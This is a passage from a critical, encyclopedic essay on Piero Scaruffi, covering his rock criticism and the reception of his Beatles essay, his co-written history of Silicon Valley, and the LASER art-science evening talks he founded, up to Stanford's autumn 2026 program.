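His case for ranking "alternative" music above "mainstream" music is weaker. He says that any musician is flattered to be called alternative and upset to be called mainstream, and concludes that everybody secretly agrees with him. But musicians may prefer the word because they like to be thought original, and their preference isn't evidence that alternative records are better.

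Scaruffi believes that taste depends on knowledge, and that people who have heard a lot of music tend to reach the same conclusions. This is hard to check among his own readers, because people who learn the history of rock from his pages will tend to agree with him whether or not he is right. The Sputnikmusic interviewer remembered users of the site Listology, around 2006, whose lists of favorite albums more or less copied Scaruffi's.

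Scaruffi told Sputnikmusic that he can't tell a C from an E and dislikes 95 percent of the popular music he hears, but he doesn't think either disqualifies him. He argues that a scientist who writes a history of art may notice things that professionals miss or dare not say, because the scientist doesn't know what museums and galleries expect and doesn't depend on them for a living. He thinks rock needs such outsiders even more, because the music industry spends so much on publicity.

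### The Beatles essay

He applies these ideas most famously in *Beatles* (Scaruffi, 1999). He complains that rock critics mistake sales for greatness, whereas jazz critics honor Duke Ellington and John Coltrane, who were not the best sellers of their day. He says that other musicians had already done everything the Beatles became famous for, and that the band kept writing three-minute songs while the Velvet Underground and Frank Zappa were composing long suites. He credits their producer, George Martin, with the most innovative part of their records. He accuses the band of making rock and roll safe for the white middle class by removing its Black elements. He rates their fourteen albums between 3 and 7, with *Sgt. Pepper's Lonely Hearts Club Band* and *Abbey Road* at the top.

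The essay is a useful correction for anyone who thinks the Beatles invented psychedelic rock or the idea of the rock band. Its argument about length is less convincing. Scaruffi writes that a song remains a song however good it is, just as toothpaste remains toothpaste, but he never explains why a twenty-minute piece should be worth more than a short one.

albumreviews.blog's *arguing with piero scaruffi*, a critical post by an album reviewer, objects that he ignores songwriting. It compares two songs from 1967, Paul McCartney's "Penny Lane" and the Velvet Underground's "Heroin". The printed excerpt of "Heroin" alternates between two chords, while "Penny Lane" moves through a long and unusual series of them and still works as a pop song. The reviewer admires both songs and thinks it futile to rank them. The example is a telling one, because a critic who can't tell one note from another is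 likely to miss much of what McCartney was doing.

The essay also contradicts itself on fact and judgment. Scaruffi says the Beatles came together to bring the sound of the Beach Boys to Europe, but he dates the founding of the Beatles to 1960 and the arrival of the Beach Boys to 1962. He calls George Harrison a pathetic guitarist in one passage and describes his style as formidable in another. In 2016 he told Sputnikmusic that *Revolver* was one of the worst albums he had ever heard, but in the essay he gives it a 5, higher than six other Beatles albums.

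### Reception

Scaruffi reproduces several hostile Italian reviews among his clippings. He says that very few people who reviewed his history of rock had read it, and that one who certainly had "didn't like it at all". He calls a review of his 1991 guide to avant-garde and new-age music scathing, and adds that none of his books were praised in Italy. He doesn't give the reviewers' reasons in his captions.

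The site had a warmer reception in the United States. In October 2006 Dan Morrell profiled it in *The New York Times* under the headline "The Greatest Web Site of All Time" and called the volume of work "staggering" for "a one-man operation". The headline looks like a joke about Scaruffi's fondness for ranking things, but he cites it in his biography without comment.

Some people who then visited the site were unimpressed. flowncars' *Thousand by thousand* (2006), a blog post published the day after the profile appeared, gave the rock list the benefit of the doubt but called the film list "absolutely generic". *Citizen Kane* was at the top, and only five of the first hundred films were by non-Western directors. Similarly, albumreviews.blog points out that Scaruffi's favorites in jazz and classical music, such as Coltrane and Beethoven, are the usual ones. He could answer that jazz and classical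 critics know their history and have chosen well, but that defense doesn't apply to film. By his own theory, an outsider free of the establishment's influence should have produced a less familiar film list.

Sherman, who had called himself a disciple as a teenager, was a senior at Cornell when he wrote his column. By his count, Scaruffi's top 100 rock albums included fewer than 20 women and no people of color. The absence of people of color fits poorly with Scaruffi's complaint that the Beatles took the Black music out of rock and roll, although he puts Chuck Berry first on his list of the most influential musicians. Sherman also thought that Scaruffi had lost touch with what pop music meant to people in 2017.

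In *Captain Beefheart*, a piece in the Iowa magazine Little Village, the writer says he had grown sick of every song he owned and wanted a list of great rock music by someone with a method. He found Scaruffi's online history within seconds and came to enjoy *Trout Mask Replica* through it. Even albumreviews.blog calls the list "a goldmine of gems for adventurous music fans" and complains mainly about followers who treat his opinions as objective facts. The post quotes Nathan Osbourne, a writer for the online magazine *Perfect Sound Forever*, who thought that Scaruffi's style encouraged "uncritical copy-catting" and played on readers' anxieties about their own sophistication. Osbourne's article comes closest to an assessment of Scaruffi's method by a music writer. Musicologists and leading rock critics do not appear to have examined it.

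The Beatles essay made people joke about him as well as treat him as an authority. According to Know Your Meme, a site that documents Internet jokes, it became a "copypasta", a text that people repeatedly paste into discussions, on /mu/, the music board of the forum 4chan. The Pitt News reported in *mu 4chans best kept secret* that the board's users discussed him regularly, and one of them translated his Beyoncé page into Italian. Scaruffi complained in 2010 that Beatles fans had made him "some kind of Internet celebrity" for that essay alone and ignored his thousands of other pages. The board's users did not adopt all of his tastes, as their favorites include Radiohead and Kanye West, both of whom he lists among the most overrated musicians.

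## The history of Silicon Valley and the LASER talks

Scaruffi was writing about Silicon Valley for Italian readers in the 1990s, long before he published a book on it. He had written for the science pages of the Turin newspaper *La Stampa* since 1987, and his column "Qui Silicon Valley" ran in *ZeroUno*, a Mondadori magazine he wrote for from 1991 until at least 1998, the date of the latest *ZeroUno* article among his clippings. Nobody else seems to have written about the column, and it is unclear how many people read it.

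### A chronicle in two voices

Scaruffi wrote *A History of Silicon Valley* with Arun Rao, an investor and lawyer who had worked at two investment firms in the region. The Chinese book site Douban lists the first edition as a 537-page book published in April 2011 by Omniware, Scaruffi's usual imprint, but Scaruffi often dates it to 2012. The book covers 1900 to 2010, roughly from the first radio companies to Facebook.

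Rao and Scaruffi divided the work. The next edition of *A History of Silicon Valley* (Rao and Scaruffi, 2012) lists in its contents seventeen chapters by Scaruffi in chronological order, with titles such as "The Hippies" and "The Hobbyists". Rao wrote case studies of companies, investors and failed start-ups. Rao's subtitle for the book is "The Largest Creation of Wealth in History", and Scaruffi's is "A Moral Tale".

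Rao and Scaruffi describe the book as the first history of Silicon Valley from 1900 to 2010. Scaruffi's bibliography includes John McLaughlin's *Silicon Valley: 110 Year Renaissance* (2008), which, judging by its title, covers about the same period. The claim is therefore doubtful unless it refers to the amount of detail.

In the introduction to *A History of Silicon Valley*, Scaruffi (2010) complains that earlier books were collections of essays based on a few biographies. He wanted detail, and set out to assemble the facts before drawing conclusions. He took most of his names and dates from computer magazines of the time.

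### Why there?

Scaruffi sees the Bay Area's history as a chain of industries. Gold led to railways, then to shipping and ports. The ports needed electric power and radio, so the region acquired electrical engineers and electronics companies. Electronics led to semiconductors, the microprocessor, the personal computer and software. People who made fortunes from the Internet invested them in biotechnology and green energy. This account doesn't explain why each new industry grew up in the Bay Area rather than around another port.

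His main answer is creativity, which he traces to the local counterculture and its habits of freedom, cooperation and play. He thinks business historians miss this because they don't know the counterculture, whereas he has written a thousand pages on rock music. He adds in a postscript that he has no sympathy for the hippie movement or recreational drugs. He gives almost as much credit to hobbyists, who tinkered with new technology for its own sake, far from the big companies of the East. He also calls the government the biggest venture capitalist. The armed forces paid for much of the early work on radio and electronics, and NASA was the main customer for the first integrated circuits.

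It is hard to tell how much each of these causes mattered. The Boston area also had great universities and plenty of military money, yet its computer industry fell behind. AnnaLee Saxenian's *Regional Advantage*, a well-known 1990s comparison of the two regions, attributes the difference largely to Californian engineers, who moved between companies and shared what they knew. Scaruffi plays down such networks and says that the West had a stronger anti-establishment spirit. We can't tell which explanation is right from the Bay Area's history alone, because the region had both the networks and the anti-establishment spirit.

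His most provocative claim is that Silicon Valley "invented very little". He points out that the transistor, the personal computer, the Internet and the web all came from elsewhere, and says the Valley's real talent is spotting inventions that will upset society and making money from them. This is a useful corrective, but he overstates it. His own chapter on the late 1970s includes a new kind of rewritable memory chip from Intel and work at Stanford and Berkeley on public-key encryption, which lets two people who have never met exchange secret messages.

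He also lists industries that had a strong base in the Valley but never grew big, which in 2010 included artificial intelligence. The growth of OpenAI and Anthropic, both based in San Francisco, has since made that entry out of date.

He bases the contrast with Europe on his own experience. When engineers at the European multinational where he worked for a decade proposed a product, the managers asked whether anyone else had made it. They considered it too late if someone had and unnecessary if nobody had. He doesn't name the company, but it must be Olivetti. "A decade" from 1982 fits 1991 better than 1995 as the year he left. The story is funny but unfair to Olivetti, which let him set up an artificial intelligence center when few Italian companies had one.

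### The Apple I

Scaruffi argues from detail, as in his chapter on 1976–80. Steve Wozniak, an engineer at Hewlett-Packard, wanted a computer of his own that could run a real programming language. He couldn't afford the Intel or Motorola processors, which cost about $170, so he used one that cost $20. A programming language also needed more memory than earlier personal computers had. The usual chips, called static memory, were expensive. Dynamic memory was much cheaper, but it loses its contents unless the machine keeps refreshing them. Wozniak worked out how to refresh it with few parts, then wrote the language software himself because none existed for his processor.

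Scaruffi concludes that the Apple I came from a wish to own a computer and a lack of money, not from a business plan. The example is good evidence for his view of hobbyists and more convincing than his general remarks about creativity, because the reader can trace each choice to a price.

The rest of the chapter shows that the Apple II owed its success to more than the hobbyist who created it. Mike Markkula, who had retired at 32 on his stock from Fairchild and Intel, funded the machine. In 1978 Apple sold 20,000 machines, while Tandy, a former shoe business from Texas, sold 100,000. Apple II sales took off only after Dan Bricklin, a business student at Harvard, developed VisiCalc, the first spreadsheet for personal computers.

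Scaruffi promises to stick to the facts, but a chronicle this dense is bound to contain mistakes. He writes that Apple raised $1.3 billion when it went public in 1980, but the company sold 4.6 million shares at $22 each, which comes to about $100 million.

### Editions and reception

The book has grown through five editions, which Scaruffi names after the colors of their covers:

| Edition | Year | Contents |
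|---|---|---|
| Red | 2011 | Chapters by both authors, 537 pages |
| Blue | 2013 | Rao's revision of the whole book, as an ebook only |
| Green | 2016 | Scaruffi's chapters only, 500 pages |
| Yellow | 2019 | Scaruffi's update in two volumes |
| Purple | 2023 | Two volumes and 700 pages, with a new chapter on recent years |

The two volumes cover the twentieth and twenty-first centuries. The publisher's synopsis of the 2019 edition at the bookseller Blackwell's describes society as the book's real protagonist. That description fits Scaruffi's introduction better than Rao's case studies.

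According to Scaruffi, the first edition sold out within weeks. He doesn't say how many copies he printed, and the book had no outside publisher to confirm this. He also says the 2014 Chinese translation came sixth in a Xinhua news agency readers' poll on the year's most influential books, though elsewhere he has put it seventh.

The only independent review found is by Enrico Beltramini, a business and church historian, who called the first edition "courageous and brilliant" in the journal *Ex Historia*. He preferred the chapters on the years after the crash of 2000 to the account of the Bay Area's culture, although Scaruffi considers culture central. According to his summary, the authors argue that the Valley of risk-taking rebels has given way to a "financial-industrial complex" in which investors back safe founders, and founders hope to sell their companies to Google or Microsoft because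 they can no longer take them public. The claim about going public soon became dated, since Facebook did so in 2012.

Beltramini also criticized the authors for saying that a new generation has replaced the one of the dotcom boom without examining how the two differ or what the older one left behind. The criticism is reasonable. Scaruffi's year-by-year method records who founded what but leaves little room to compare one generation with the next.

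### China and California

The history's most active foreign publisher was in China. A second Chinese edition followed in 2016, and Goodreads lists a third, *硅谷百年史第3版*, a three-volume set that covers events up to 2015 and still credits Rao. Scaruffi says he has lectured widely in China since 2015.

He also produced two books with the Chinese journalist Jinxia Niu. The first, *Humankind 2.0*, is about future technology and grew out of her interviews with him for *Zheshang*, a magazine in Hangzhou. Scaruffi (2016) explains in his English notes, *"Humankind 2.0" or "Thinking the Unthinkable"*, that Niu wrote the Chinese text by paraphrasing what he had told her, and that James Yan, a former president of Huawei's American branch, edited the book. He dates the book to 2016 in the notes and to 2017 elsewhere. Four of the interviews were about artificial intelligence, and his notes on the first of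 these open with his usual answer that his only fear is that it won't arrive.

Scaruffi's second book with Niu, *Peace Technology* (2019), came out of a 2017 project with Stanford's Peace Innovation Lab. He had already met people from the lab through his evening talks, where Mark Nelson spoke in December 2016.

His interest in China also shaped his work on California. In the chapter on the late 1970s he had listed hardware companies founded by Chinese immigrants, among them Lam Research and Solectron. He published *A History of California* in 2025 and followed it with a 600-page expansion, *A Cultural History of California* (Scaruffi, 2026). Its contents list includes chapters on five waves of Chinese immigration and one called "How Taiwan Saved Silicon Valley". Most of the other chapters are on the arts, from the bohemians to the music of Los Angeles in this century. The Silicon Valley book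 had credited the counterculture in general terms, and here he has space to describe the artists themselves.

### From the book to the talks

In the 2010 introduction, Scaruffi says that laboratories full of "hyper-specialists" can only improve existing technology, and that new ideas come from elsewhere. He notes that Athens, Renaissance Italy, and Paris and Berlin around 1900 were centers of art and technology at the same time. On LASER's website, he gives the same belief as a reason for holding the talks, suggesting that unorthodox interdisciplinary thinking may be the real secret of Silicon Valley's success and that it was no coincidence that the series began in the Bay Area.

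The history only partly supports this. Rich cities attract both artists and engineers, so finding them in the same place doesn't show that one group helped the other. Wozniak's breakthrough with memory drew on his extensive knowledge of electronics. People can still enjoy hearing a chemist and a choreographer at the same LASER event, even if they doubt that such events led to the microprocessor.

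LASER stands for Leonardo Art Science Evening Rendezvous. Its stated aim is to help bridge the "two cultures" that C. P. Snow, a British novelist and scientist, described in a 1959 lecture. Snow thought that scientists and literary intellectuals had become almost unable to talk to each other. He complained that people who laughed at scientists for not reading Shakespeare could not state the second law of thermodynamics. Scaruffi also wants to reach the general public. He says the "A" for art should be an "H" for humanities.

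Scaruffi had served on the board of Leonardo/ISAST from 2000 to 2002. The society's profile of him also lists two short pieces in its journal, *Leonardo*, one from 2001 and an editorial from April 2008, "Restoring the Continuum". In December 2007 he proposed that the scientists' group meet before the society's fortieth-anniversary celebrations. According to his chronology in the LASER archive, the meeting took place without a title on January 14, 2008, at San Francisco State University's building on Market Street, and the invitation went to 56 people. In February he thought of the name "Leonardo Art Science Evenings", and Roger Malina, the society's chairman, added "Rendezvous".

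### How an evening works

Rhizome's *Leonardo Art Science Evening Rendezvous (LASER)* announces the fourth evening, in July 2008, and shows the format. The evening starts with half an hour of socializing. Talks of 15 to 30 minutes follow on online identity, art and the brain, and the society's work abroad. Then the composer Robert Rich speaks on unusual tuning systems and the artist Lynette Cook on painting the planets of other stars. The evening ends with an hour of discussion and more socializing.

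Entry is free, and people in the audience may briefly introduce their own work. Under LASER's guidelines, hosts should choose speakers by recommendation, balance men and women, and avoid themes. According to the guidelines, speakers want longer talks, themes and panels, but audiences don't. Scaruffi has made exceptions to the rule on themes, such as an evening in 2016 for the centennial of Dada, the anti-art movement.

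Scaruffi has also invited people who disagree with him. In February 2013, the year he published his essay against the Singularity, the Stanford speakers included Luke Muehlhauser, then head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which warned of superintelligent machines.

### Local evenings and a worldwide program

Scaruffi started a second series in February 2009 in Mountain View, at the SETI Institute, which searches for life beyond Earth. That July the San Francisco series moved to the University of San Francisco, where the chemist Tami Spector became co-chair. The Mountain View series moved to Stanford in August 2011, and Scaruffi now chairs it with the chemical engineer Curtis Frank. Scaruffi added a Berkeley series in 2013, but the archive lists no Berkeley evenings between February 2018 and the pandemic.

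Scaruffi runs or has run these evenings himself. Other people chair the rest, and Leonardo/ISAST coordinates them. Victoria Vesna started a series in Los Angeles in 2013, and Heather Barnett started one in London in 2014. Scaruffi dates the Washington series to 2010 on one page and to 2013 on another. He writes that by 2015 he had lost track of the new ones.

On the current LASER home page, Scaruffi counts more than 50 universities and cultural institutions on four continents as of 2025. The society's *LASER Talks* reports talks in over 50 cities on five continents, and Arizona State University, which hosts a series in Tempe, mentions more than 60 others. The totals probably differ because series start and stop, but they all show that the idea spread well beyond its founder. Life Science Zurich describes a monthly series there that is also meant to build a network between artists and scientists.

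UC Santa Cruz (2013) also introduced Scaruffi as LASER's founder when it announced its first LASER evening. It advertised his talk on the history of creativity from the pyramid of Cheops to Silicon Valley, subtitled "5000 years of Art/Science Misunderstandings".

### LAST and SMMMASH

Scaruffi also ran two smaller projects alongside LASER. From about 2011 he organized the Stanford Multidisciplinary Multimedia Meetings of the Arts, Sciences and Humanities (SMMMASH) at Stanford. In 2014 he founded the Life, Art, Science and Technology (LAST) festival, which combined talks with interactive installations, workshops and performances. Its later venues included San Jose State University in 2017 and the SLAC physics laboratory in 2018.

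The Thymos Foundation says unpaid volunteers started the festival with no budget, as an offshoot of LASER. The artists paid their own expenses to exhibit, which kept the festival independent but must have excluded some who could not afford it.

### Stanford in autumn 2026

Stanford Continuing Studies' *Stanford LASER (Leonardo Art Science Evening Rendezvous)* lists ten talks on four dates between September and December 2026. Four have "AI" in the title. On September 24 the neuroscientist David Eagleman asked what AI will mean for artists. On November 18 Julia Markel, a computer science student, spoke on which self AI remembers, and Vinod Menon, a professor of psychiatry and behavioral sciences, spoke on the self and consciousness in the age of AI. On December 10 Stephen Quake is due to explain how AI is changing cell biology.

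Two more talks are about the same technology under other names, bringing the total to six out of ten. Jay McClelland compared the strengths and weaknesses of real and artificial minds in September, and Hermann Kumbong's December talk is on alternatives to autoregression, the method by which most language models produce text one piece at a time. The share isn't always so high. A year earlier, *An Evening of Art & Science at The Hub this Wednesday (10/15)* (Jarvis, 2025) announced an evening chaired by Scaruffi on photography, dance and deserts.

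Seven of the ten speakers in the autumn program are scientists or science students, and only three are women, despite the guidelines. The artists Kathy Aoki and Liat Berdugo each shared an evening with two of the scientists, but all three speakers on December 10 are scientists, including the physicist Roger Blandford, who is to talk about black holes. Richard Zenith is the only speaker on December 16, when he is to talk on Zoom about the Portuguese poet Fernando Pessoa.
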